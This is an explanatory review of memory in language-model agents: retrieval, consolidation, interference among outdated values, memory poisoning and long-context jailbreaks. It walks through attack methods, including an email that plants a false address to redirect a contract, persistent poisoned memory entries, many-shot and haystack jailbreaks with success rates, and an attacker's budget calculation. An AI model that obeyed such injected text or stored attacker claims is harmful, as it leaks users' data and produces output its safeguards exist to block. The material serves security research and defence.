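# Memory growth and poisoning risks in language model agents and long-context systems

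## How language model systems remember and how memory is poisoned

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. In ordinary use, its parameters do not change and it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the system must supply any information it needs about a particular user again as input. Systems built on LLMs therefore remember by putting earlier material back into the text the model reads, or by writing records to an external store and searching it later. An agent, which is a language model running in a loop with access to tools such as a mail client or a browser, usually does both.

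In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or hostile content into the memory store, and that content influences later sessions that don't involve the attacker.

### The context window and retrieval

The context window is the text a model can read when it produces its next output. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has attached and any tool results. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) compares the window to human working memory because its capacity is limited and everything in it shares the same space.

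Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fills part of the window from a larger collection. An embedding model first converts every passage in the collection into a vector, a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings receive similar vectors. The system converts the user's question in the same way and scores each passage by how closely its vector d points in the direction of the question's vector q. The usual score is cosine similarity:

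sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A score near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The system then copies the k highest-scoring passages into the window, where k is the retrieval budget. It leaves out any passage ranked lower, even one that would have been useful. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. In Du's example, a user asks why something crashed, and the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but the stored sentence most similar to the question may be something else.

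Agent memory uses much of the same machinery as RAG. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that classical RAG searches documents that somebody else maintains, whereas an agent adds to its own memory store as it works, though they concede that the boundary has blurred. Who writes to the store still matters for security, because an attacker has to get a document into a collection to poison it, but can sometimes poison an agent's memory just by showing the agent text that it then stores.

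### One preference, from correction to use

Du describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In one of his examples, which shows all three steps, a user corrects an assistant's date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February.

The first step is writing to memory. In some assistants, including ChatGPT, the model calls a memory tool when something seems worth keeping. In others, a separate program monitors the conversation and extracts facts from it, as Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hidden in Memory*. Mem0, an open-source memory framework, works this way. With either method, the store may now hold three entries, one for each correction.

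Management turns the three into a single, more useful entry recording that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. It should also merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and retire outdated entries. If the user later takes a job where everyone writes the month first, a new entry should replace the old one. Du notes that this kind of consolidation rarely happens automatically and that most current systems depend on explicit prompts or hand-written triggers for it.

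When the user asks for an invoice in March, the system has to retrieve the date preference. Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish several designs. A system can take the entries most similar to the request, but it may then miss the date preference, since the request doesn't mention dates. It can have a second model pick the relevant entries. Or it can place every entry in the context window each time, which always includes the preference but uses space on everything else in the store. In all of these designs, the retrieved entry ends up as text in the context window alongside the request. The system then relies on both ways of remembering, because a retrieved entry still has to compete with the rest of the window for the model's attention.

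Du writes the loop as a pair of equations:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

At step t, the agent chooses an action a based on its input x, its goals g and what the reading function R returns from memory M. The update function U then computes the new memory from the old memory, the input, the action, the environment's feedback o and any reward r. Because actions affect what is stored in memory, which in turn affects later actions, one bad write can affect many later steps.

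Memory entries can hold facts, experiences or procedures. The date preference and a colleague's email address are factual memory. The three dated corrections are experience memory, which records particular events. Procedural memory holds the way to do something, such as the steps for issuing an invoice. In Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, procedural memory consists of routines that the agent has verified and stored as runnable code. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) calls the first two kinds semantic and episodic, while Hu and colleagues use the terms factual, experiential and working memory.

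The harm a false entry can do depends partly on what kind of entry it is. A false fact may spoil an answer, but an agent may carry out a false procedure step by step. The entry's provenance (the record of where it came from and how it has changed) and its authority (what it is entitled to do) also matter. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a stored preference can silently set the default arguments of a tool call. The preference then directs the agent rather than just informing it, often without anyone having decided that it should.

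### Why a longer window does not replace a store

Language model systems still need separate memory to carry information between sessions, even though context windows have grown a great deal. A larger window helps recall within a session, but its contents do not automatically carry over to the next, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. A developer can save the whole transcript and send it again with every request, but the transcript is then a memory store outside the model that returns everything at each retrieval.

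How well that rule works depends on the task. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared giving a model the full history with using a memory store built on Mem0. The store saved each extracted fact as a vector of 1,536 numbers and returned the 20 most similar facts for each question. On LongMemEval, a test with conversations of about 100,000 tokens, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini answered 82.4% of questions correctly with the full history and 49.0% with the store. On LoCoMo, where conversations are much shorter, the figures were 92.9% and 57.7%. On PersonaMem v2, which tests consistency about a user's personal details, the gap was only about seven points. Extraction explains most of the loss, since it had reduced some 101,600 tokens of conversation to about 2,900 tokens of facts. A different model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored only 48.2% on LongMemEval with the full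 history, so having the text in the window did not guarantee that a model would use it.

The store can cost less than the full history, however. Extracting facts requires an initial outlay, but each question then costs little, while the full history must be paid for with every question. Even with a 90% discount for repeated input, the store became cheaper after about ten turns with a 100,000-token history.

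Du takes a less favourable view of long windows and cites MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. Replacing an agent that actively managed its memory with one that had only a long context cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. This is compatible with the results on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, which mostly test recall of what someone said, a task for which a full transcript is hard to beat. MemoryArena tests whether an agent can use what it has learned. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also tested only one memory pipeline, in which a small model did the extraction, so their results may understate what memory pipelines can do.

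When the context window eventually fills up, many systems resort to compaction, replacing a long history with a summary. Du warns that repeated summarization loses rare details first. In his example, an instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first summary but is gone by the third.

### One false email, three kinds of attack

Suppose an attacker emails someone who uses an AI assistant to handle mail. The attacker claims that a colleague, Maria, has a new address, which actually belongs to the attacker.

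In an indirect prompt injection, the email also contains a hidden instruction to send Maria's latest contract to the new address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the email, treats the instruction as a command and sends the contract. The attack works because a model cannot reliably tell authoritative instructions from untrusted content, a weakness that *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) makes central to its definition. The instruction can keep affecting the rest of the task in agents that carry their accumulated context from step to step, because it remains in that context at each step, as *AgentSys* (2026) points out. An instruction in an email is not proof of an attack, since the real Maria might ask for the contract to be sent to a new address. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore uses authorization as the test, which here means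 whether the sender had the right to redirect the contract.

Context injection is the wider category of placing any attacker-chosen text in the context a model reads, whether or not the text contains an instruction. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, divide an agent's context into the user's prompt, external data, static knowledge and the interaction history, and treat an attack as a change to one or more of these parts. An attacker with access to the saved conversation could skip the email and insert a false exchange in which the user has already confirmed Maria's new address. The assistant would then read this exchange as part of its own history.

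Memory poisoning may have no visible effect on the day it happens. The assistant summarises the inbox and stores the new address as a fact about Maria. Three weeks later, the user asks it to send her a contract. The email is no longer in the context window, and the user may have deleted it, but the assistant retrieves the stored address and sends the contract to the attacker. A filter that examines only the current conversation would find an ordinary request and an ordinary-looking memory entry. Poisoned entries can also come from web pages, completed tasks and the system's own summaries. In a trace from *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, an instruction from an email entered memory in session 1 and was still at the top of the agent's memory input before session 20.

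These attacks overlap. An attacker may poison memory by using an indirect prompt injection to make the assistant save a false entry. When that entry is later loaded into the context window, the attacker's text enters the context again. The entry need not contain an instruction, since a false statement about an address is enough.

### When a poisoning succeeds

According to Pulipaka and colleagues, a memory poisoning attack succeeds only if the system stores the attacker's content, retrieves it in a later session, and behaves differently because of it. Memory systems often rewrite what they save, but the stored version only needs to keep the relevant meaning, according to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026). Retrieval can also be indirect. *MemoryDojo* records a case in which the search returned only harmless facts, but a link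 from one of them brought a poisoned record into the context.

The overall probability is a product:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved given stored) × P(acted on given retrieved)

In an invented example, an attacker sends the email about Maria to 100 people, and 50 of their assistants store the false address. When the users next ask to write to Maria, 20 of those 50 assistants retrieve the entry, and 12 of the 20 send the message to the attacker. The probability of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, and halving any one of the three factors would halve it.

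That is the risk for a single later request, but an entry can remain in memory through many requests. With the same invented numbers, a poisoned assistant goes wrong on any given request with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If ten requests were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.76¹⁰), or about 0.47. The true figure would be lower because real requests are not independent, and an entry that ranks too low for one message to Maria will probably rank too low for the next. Even so, repeated use pushes the total towards P(stored), so a low success rate per request can understate the overall risk.

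Conditional rates mislead in the opposite direction, by making an attack look more successful than it is. In one test by Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacker tried to change what an agent did, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled its own memory. The model stored 6.5% of the planted memories. For later requests on a related subject, retrieval succeeded 94% of the time, and the model acted on 60% of the memories it was given. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of under 4%. This is only an estimate, since the memories that a system stores most readily may not be the ones it acts on most readily.

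The names of these rates are also confusing, because studies use the same words for different stages. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), "attack success" means only that the system stored the poison. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses the phrase for several later stages.

| What happened | Pulipaka and colleagues | *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* | *MIND* |
|---|---|---|---|
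| The system stored the poison | Injection rate | Attack success rate | Injection success rate, per attack query |
| The system retrieved it | Retrieval rate, given storage | No separate rate | Attack success rate at retrieval, per retrieval operation |
| It changed behaviour | Adversarial usage rate, given retrieval | "Retrieval success rate", given storage | Attack success rate at the agent stage, given retrieval |
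| The whole attack worked | End-to-end success rate | The two rates together | End-to-end attack success rate, counting every wrong final answer |

A headline figure of 80% could therefore describe a serious threat or the first step of an attack that usually fails later.

The formula also shows why the effect of memory growth is uncertain. An agent that reads and stores more material gives outsiders more chances to plant something. A fuller store also contains more good entries that compete with the poison for the same k places. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) hypothesises that these good entries make an attack less likely to succeed, while a larger retrieval budget makes it more likely. But competition can push Maria's real address out of the results as well as the false one. Researchers call this interference, the failure to recall or use the right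 item because similar items compete with it. Measurements are needed to determine which of these effects prevails.

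## Competition inside the context window

Interference can occur even in a system without a memory store. If a long document records a fact each time it changes, the context window holds every outdated value along with the current one. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested how well models pick out the current value. In its example, a patient's blood pressure is 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, so a model asked for the current value should answer 125.

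### The overwritten-values experiment

The test replaced the patient's chart with a stream of word pairs. Each pair had a key, which named a category such as "landform", and a value from that category, such as "valley". The main version had 46 keys, and each key received between 3 and 400 values in turn. The updates were shuffled so that no key was updated twice in a row. The prompt named the keys before and after the stream, and the model had to report the last value of each. Its score was the share it got right.

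At 400 updates per key, the stream contains 18,400 pairs, of which 18,354 are out of date. The correct value for a key is always its last one. Wang and Sun chose this rule to keep the search easy, so that most errors would come from confusing similar items.

The models ranged in size from Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (more than 600 billion), and included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. Testing ended in May 2025, and newer models have since replaced many of them.

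Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Medium-sized models began with perfect scores, and all but one had dropped to 0% by 400 updates. The largest models still had relatively high accuracy at that point, so for them the paper's claim of a decline "toward zero" is an extrapolation. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of shuffled, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that differed between models and then collapsed.

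The errors changed as the updates accumulated. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually the value just before the latest one. With more, wrong answers came from much earlier in the stream. At the highest loads, many answers were words that had never appeared in the stream, and a substantial share of the rest came from the first few updates. The dataset's page, *pi-llm*, describes the same drift towards the first value. Except at the highest loads, a wrong answer therefore tends to be a value that was once correct, which makes it hard for a user to spot.

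### Separating competition from length

More updates also make the input longer, so the main test cannot show which of the two lowers accuracy. Wang and Sun therefore ran a version with a fixed input length. The stream always had 46 keys with the same number of updates each (125 in one series, 350 in another), but the model had to track and report anywhere from one key to all 46. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% when tracking two keys and below 5% when tracking all 46, a drop that length alone can't explain.

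The result complicates the interference account, because each key had just as many outdated values in the easy condition as in the hard one, yet the model coped with them when it had only two keys to track. Wang and Sun conclude that the tracked keys draw on a single limited capacity, similar to human working memory. A simpler explanation is that giving 46 correct answers in one response is harder than giving two. Under either explanation, developers can expect better recall if they ask for fewer things at once.

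In a regression on 30 open models, model size predicted resistance to interference (p = 0.005), but context window length did not (p = 0.886). Together, the two explained only 26% of the variation between models.

Wang and Sun also adapted a test from research on human memory, which shows that people recall long words less well than short ones. They joined several words into one long value and kept the number of updates at 20. With ten-word values, every model scored below 40%. With forty-word values, most scored near zero, although Grok 3 scored about 10%. They treat longer values as another way of using up the same capacity. But a longer value also gives the model more text to copy without a mistake and lengthens the input, so this test isolates competition less cleanly than the fixed-length test.

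### What prompting changed

Telling a model to ignore the old values hardly helped. Wang and Sun inserted an instruction partway through the stream to forget all earlier updates to a particular key. At 100 updates, this changed accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and GPT-4.1-mini got worse. Errors now clustered around the instruction, with models often choosing a value from just before it. Wang and Sun also prompted models to work out where the answers were. The models correctly replied that the answers were at the end of the stream, but this did not help them report the right values.

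Step-by-step reasoning did not help much either. In three of four comparisons, the reasoning version of a model did no better than the ordinary version. The reasoning versions could only complete tests of up to about 100 updates, because on longer tests their reasoning used up the output space.

One intervention did work. Wang and Sun inserted a made-up exchange in which a user asks for the current values, an assistant supplies invented answers, and the user then begins a new task with the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45, though accuracy still fell as updates accumulated. The method works by making the model discount everything before the break, which is a drawback if the user still needs earlier facts. It is also a harmless example of context injection, because a false history changed which text the model relied on.

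### One possible mechanism

Attention, the operation that lets a language model draw on earlier text, offers one way to see how a correct item could lose to many weaker ones. An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a score s. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Suppose that one position holds the current value and n others hold outdated ones. The outdated positions all score s, while the current one leads them by g and so scores s + g. The weight on the current value is then:

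w = exp(s + g) / (exp(s + g) + n·exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + n·exp(−g))

With g = 5, the weight is about 0.94 when n = 10, 0.60 when n = 100 and 0.13 when n = 1,000, even though the current value leads every competitor by the same margin in each case. When n = 1,000, each competitor receives less than a thousandth of the total weight, but together they receive 87% of it. Keeping a weight of 0.94 against 1,000 competitors would require raising g from 5 to about 9.6, because the lead needed to hold a given weight grows with the logarithm of n.

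*Learning to Forget* (2026), a paper on reducing this kind of interference, points out that standard attention includes every stored position in every computation and has no mechanism to selectively suppress stale ones. Softmax can make a position's weight very small but never exactly zero.

This calculation describes one idealised attention head and does not establish the cause of the measured errors. A real model combines many heads across many layers, and the competitors do not all have the same score. The formula also does not explain the fixed-length result. In that experiment, each key had the same number of outdated values whether the model had to report two keys or 46, so the formula gives the same weight in both cases. Accuracy still fell from nearly 100% to below 5%.

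### Histories with several targets

Agents often need earlier values as well as the latest one. A programmer might ask what changed between an old version of a package and the current one, which requires the agent to find both. *MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 15,600 questions about histories of changing information. Some histories are strings of simple statements about people moving around and picking things up. Others are long dialogues with users whose preferences shift, revision histories of Wikipedia articles, or commit histories of GitHub projects. The histories average 138,800 tokens and 86 updates, and the longest has 1.8 million tokens.

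The main test compared six systems, all of which used Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to generate answers. One read the full history, two retrieved passages from it, and three built and maintained a memory. On average, they correctly answered 47.5% of questions about the latest state, 21.0% of those about an earlier state, and 26.5% of those that required ordering, counting or comparing events. MemAgent, one of the three that maintained a memory, had the best overall score, at 33.4%. The scoring required an exact match, which is harsh on some questions. With partial credit, the average on questions about the order of events rises from 24.0% to 34.7%.

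The simple statements give the clearest evidence that length is not the only problem, because none of those histories exceeds about 900 tokens. In tests by Lee and colleagues, accuracy with the full history fell from 98% with at most 10 facts to 44% with 81 or more. On questions about earlier states, it fell from 94% to 9%. Some of this drop may come from harder questions, since the set of answerable questions changed as the history grew.

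Old values can obstruct recall of a new one (proactive interference), as in the overwritten-values experiment, and new values can obstruct recall of an old one (retroactive interference). *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared the two and found that proactive interference did more damage in all 39 models tested, the reverse of the usual finding in people. In the scores above, questions about earlier states were harder, which points to retroactive interference, but a question about an article "42 edits before the latest version" also requires the system to find the right edit. Adding dates to the facts and the questions greatly reduced the losses on older states, which suggests that finding the right point in the history was a large part of the difficulty.

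*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* also differs from Wang and Sun on invented answers. It found them in fewer than 1% of cases, whereas Wang and Sun saw many at high loads. Both found that models tend to fall back on early values.

### Failing to retrieve and failing to use

An agent that retrieves memories can fail because the right memory never reaches the context window, or because the memory arrives but goes unused. Lee and colleagues measured these failures separately on the Wikipedia histories, using four systems. The necessary evidence reached the answering model in 58.3% of cases. Errors in answering reduced the share of correct answers by a further 25.2 percentage points, to about 33%.

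In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what kind of competing memory causes each failure. Their main test used 50 travel-planning scenarios in which the agent had to adopt a valid change to an earlier choice. For example, a traveller who used to book hotels might now want apartments. They added as many as eight memories while keeping the request and the correct answer the same. The retriever returned three memories, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the answer. With no added memories, the agent adopted the change in 84% of cases. The table shows the results with eight added memories.

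| Retrieval method | Added memories | Right memory retrieved | Correct answer, given retrieval | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Neutral | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| Word matching | Unrelated | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| Word matching | Repeated history | 66% | 76% | 50% |
| Word matching | Conflicting value for the same detail | 34% | 100% | 34% |
| Embeddings | Neutral | 92% | 87% | 80% |
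| Embeddings | Unrelated | 82% | 80% | 66% |
| Embeddings | Repeated history | 48% | 79% | 38% |
| Embeddings | Conflicting value for the same detail | 54% | 74% | 40% |

The kind of memory mattered more than the number. With word matching, eight unrelated memories lowered performance by two percentage points, while eight conflicting ones lowered it by fifty. In a separate test that increased the total from 3 to 135 memories without targeted conflicts, the average rate of adopting valid changes fell unevenly, and only from 51% to 45.5%.

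The losses also arose at different stages. With word matching and conflicting values, the model received the right memory in only about a third of cases, but answered correctly whenever it did. With embeddings, errors arose in both retrieval and answering. With a retrieval budget of three, eight competitors are likely to displace the right memory, so these figures may overstate the problem for systems that retrieve more. However, a larger budget can also bring more competitors into the context window.

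Embeddings did better on four other datasets, where outdated values for the same detail accumulated. They lost 4 to 12 percentage points, while word matching lost 72 to 94.

Ding, Li and colleagues also tested false memories, in stores of 24 entries with the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent accepted a false memory in at most 2% of cases when it looked like ordinary noise or a recent passing mention. Acceptance rose to 23% with word matching and 12% with embeddings when the memory was presented as a lasting update, and to 26% and 14% when it was presented as an authoritative correction. The agent was therefore responding to unverified claims of authority in the entries themselves.

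### When a longer history stops helping

The history of an agent's actions also takes up space in the context window. *TIDE* (2026) measured how this history affects performance by running agents with and without it, using 17 models in five environments. Without the history, an agent saw only the task and the latest observation. The score, out of 100, is higher when an agent solves more of the tasks and solves them earlier.

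History was essential when the agent could see only part of its surroundings. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 59.0 with its history and 0 without it. Every model also did better with history on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

In three puzzles where the current observation shows everything the agent needs, history lowered the score in 11 of 51 combinations of model and puzzle. The largest loss was on FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. Phi-4-reasoning scored 70.7 there without its history and 48.8 with it. History helped in the other 40 combinations, and some of the losses were only a point or two on sets of 100 puzzles, although *TIDE* describes negative effects as widespread.

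More history also brought diminishing returns. When agents could see only their most recent turns, most of the gain came from the first five. In a test of four small models, the models scored lower with a summary than with the ordinary history in 19 of 20 cases. These results do not show that similar items were competing for attention. An agent may also do worse with its history than without it because it repeats the mistakes recorded there.

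### Whether better models remove the problem

Better models recall more from a long window. In Wang and Sun's experiment, larger models lost accuracy more slowly, and the 2026 results include a much bigger improvement. When Lee and colleagues gave the full history to Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, it correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about a single item. On questions that combine several items, it also beat every retrieval and memory system they compared it with.

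Part of this advantage comes from Gemini's larger context limit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was limited to 65,000 tokens and Gemini to a million, while the Wikipedia histories average 195,000 tokens and the dialogues 274,000. The comparison therefore reflects both how well a model resists interference and whether it can fit the text in its context. Still, a score above 80% is hard to reconcile with the view that current models can't find the right item among many similar ones.

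The improvement largely disappeared when the model received the history through a retriever or memory system, because a better model can't use evidence it never receives. Lee and colleagues measured a 55.7% gain from switching to Gemini with the full history, but an average gain of only 1.7% with those systems. SimpleMem, a memory system that compresses histories before storing them, averaged just 30.3% with Gemini models for both embedding and answering.

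Scores on developers' recall tests also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's MRCR benchmark, for example, asks a model to find one of several similar items in a long input. Wang and Sun object that such tests make the task harder mainly by lengthening the input, so a score does not show how much of the difficulty comes from competition among similar items.

Training on examples of interference has improved results, mostly on material like the training data. Ding, Li and colleagues trained a small program that sets the weights given to word matching and embeddings. Adding interference cases to its training data raised correct answers on the travel tasks from 38.6% to 68.6%, and gains across all five datasets ranged from 11 to 61 percentage points. The program retrieved the right memory more often, but it often retrieved competing ones too. A version trained with one embedding model did not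 improve the ranking of the right memory above its competitors when used with three other embedding models, although retraining it for each one did help.

Lee and colleagues instead trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to manage memory, using 1,900 examples built from simple statements. The trained model scored 62.9% on new questions of that type, compared with 36.4% for the untrained model with retrieval. It also improved on HotpotQA, an established test that requires combining facts from several documents. However, it scored lower than the untrained model with retrieval on both the Wikipedia histories (11.3% versus 19.5%) and the GitHub histories (13.1% versus 23.5%).

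## Hostile text in long context windows

A model that loses track of the current value among many outdated ones might also lose track of its safeguards. Extra text could weaken instructions in the context window, such as a rule in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), as well as habits of refusal that the model learned in training.

Two kinds of attacker add such text. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model help with something its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, such as the email about Maria, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim.

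### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anil and colleagues at Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking in 2024, an attack in which the user fills the context with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions and then asks another one. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input.

The attack's effectiveness follows a power law, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) recount in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* Work on this attack usually measures the negative log-likelihood of a harmful response, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to that response. In its simplest form, the power law is:

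−ln p = C · n^(−α)

Here n is the number of examples, and C and α are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of n shrinks the left side by the same proportion. If α were 0.5, four times as many examples would halve the left side. Researchers can therefore use short attacks to predict how longer ones will affect p.

This measure can improve steadily without producing a working attack. If −ln p falls from 100 to 50, p rises from e^(−100) to e^(−50), which is still practically zero. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's negative log-likelihood kept falling while the attack almost never succeeded. They counted harmful responses instead.

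Kim and colleagues tested 50 clearly harmful questions in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. With an ordinary instruction and 512 harmful examples, the success rate rose from 0% to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 2% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B. They then used an instruction that told the model to disregard its safeguards, and varied the text that followed. On Llama-3.1-70B, this instruction alone succeeded about 3% of the time. The table shows the results with added text. Lengths are approximate for the three kinds of example.

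| Added text | 500 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 49% | 2% | 4% | 85% |
| Harmless examples | 90% | 45% | 0% | 33% |
| Meaningless examples | 25% | 47% | 0% | 76% |
| Ordinary essays | 3% | 91% | 17% | 15% |
| Dummy text | 2% | 56% | 29% | 95% |

Harmless and even meaningless text weakened the safeguards, so the model was not simply copying harmful behaviour. But the success rate does not rise steadily with length in any row of the table, and four of the five kinds of text were less effective at 64,000 tokens than at 8,000. These figures support the claim that the amount of text matters a great deal, though adding more does not always make the attack more effective. Kim and colleagues make a stronger claim, that context length is the primary factor. The model matters too, since dummy text never raised the success rate on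 Qwen2.5-72B above about 7%.

Safety training may explain part of the pattern. Before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones. Afterwards, it resisted the harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to the harmless ones.

### The haystack experiment

The dummy text in those tests came with an instruction to disregard safeguards. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested harmless text with no such instruction. They took 80 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks, and surrounded each with model-written text on a related subject.

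The paper measured refusal and harm separately. The non-refusal rate is the share of responses that do not open with a standard refusal phrase. The attack success rate is the share that a trained classifier judged to have carried out the harmful request. A model can agree to help but produce nothing useful, so the gap between the two rates roughly indicates lost capability. Because the gap does not measure performance on ordinary tasks, it is indirect evidence for the paper's claim that safety deteriorates much faster than general capability.

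Longer text raised attack success from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mistral-7B also refused less often, but attack success fell from 58% to 54.5%, apparently because the extra text also weakened the model's ability to carry out the request.

Unrelated text had much less effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Shah and colleagues suggest that related text draws the model's attention away from the request, while unrelated text draws little attention. This explanation would fit the softmax calculation for interference, in which higher-scoring competitors receive more of the weight, but the experiment did not measure attention. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the success of dummy text in the many-shot study, unless the instruction to disregard safeguards accounts for the difference.

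The position of the request also mattered. In contexts of 20,000 tokens, attack success was highest on both Llama and Qwen when the request came first. As the request moved towards the end, Llama refused more often and produced less harm. Qwen produced the least harm when the request was in the middle, but it also refused least often there, so a failure to recall the request seems to have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues recommend that applications put the user's request after any long document. One explanation they offer is that safety training usually shows a refusal immediately after a harmful request, so a model has little practice at refusing one from thousands of tokens earlier.

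They also asked whether an attacker with a fixed budget should make many short attempts or fewer long ones. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N = B / (100 + L)

B is the total number of tokens the target model can process, L is the length of the added text, and 100 is the typical length of a request. When B was 10,000 tokens, the best L was about 1,000, which allows nine attempts instead of the 100 possible without added text. When B was 50,000, the best L was about 10,000, which allows only five attempts. In a hypothetical case where a short attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time and a long one 5%, 100 short attempts have a 9.5% chance of at least one success, while nine long ones have a 37% chance. The calculation leaves out the effort of producing the added text, which an attacker can reuse.

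### When fewer examples work better

*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) describes a different attack, which uses example sentences to give an innocent word a harmful meaning. On Llama-3-70B, the attack succeeded 75% of the time with a single example, compared with 28% for asking directly. Adding more examples made it less effective.

Tests on Google's Gemma-3 models, which ranged from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, suggest why. Small models often failed to learn the new meaning and needed more examples. Large models learned it from one, and further examples made them more likely to refuse. Yona and colleagues propose that one example leaves the model with a mixture of the two meanings, which is enough to elicit a harmful answer but not to trigger a refusal, and that more examples make the harmful meaning plain.

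Larger models were therefore better at rejecting long versions of this attack, but they were not safer overall, because an attacker could use a short version. These tests used at most 30 sentences, so they measure the effect of the number of examples more than the effect of very long windows.

### Newer models and agents

The haystack study's main results come from three small open models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They placed 100 harmful requests in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens and counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request.

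When the harmful request appeared in full, length alone had little effect on most of these models. The average share of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Six models were safe on every request at the longest length. Gemini 3 Flash was the main exception. Its share fell to 72% and then 55%.

The models responded safely much less often when they had to work out a harmful request from separate pieces of text. With the request split in two, the average share of safe responses fell from 60% with no added text to 46% at 16,000 tokens, then barely changed, reaching 45% at 64,000. Hiding the intent reduced safe responses more than lengthening the context did. The models could usually piece together harmless requests of the same form, so poor recall does not explain the failures. More reasoning before answering made the models better at refusing but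 did not eliminate unsafe responses.

Agents must also carry out tasks over several steps. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents simulated tools and harmful tasks, then added up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% without the text to about 40% with it. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's summary, although the results section describes a halving. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

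At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast refused less often but could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it was not more dangerous in this test. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not reflect caution, since its performance on harmless tasks also halved. Performance on harmful tasks fell faster when the random text came after the task than when it came before. In the haystack experiment, by contrast, an early request produced more harm. The haystack text was related to the request, while the agents received random tokens and also had to remember their task long enough to use the tools.

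### Safeguards inside the context

A system prompt that forbids harmful requests can lose its effect as the context grows. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested this by inserting text from old books between the system prompt and a jailbreak. The system prompt worked well in short contexts, but in long ones the model was easier to attack with it than without it. Methods that adjusted the model's internal activations at every token position remained much more effective, perhaps because their distance from the text the model is producing doesn't grow.

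Repeating a safeguard near the end of the context also helps. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) added one fixed example of a safe response. On Llama-3.1-8B, the example worked better after the final question than at the start of the context or among the harmful examples. It caused few additional refusals of harmless questions.

### Injected text in short and long documents

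In an indirect prompt injection, the user's request is usually harmless, so the model has to recognise that the document has no authority to give it a new task. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) tested whether document length makes this harder. They took 694 questions with short passages and expanded each passage to about 4,000 words on the same subject, keeping the sentence that contained the answer. Each question therefore had a short and a long version, so differences between questions did not affect the comparison.

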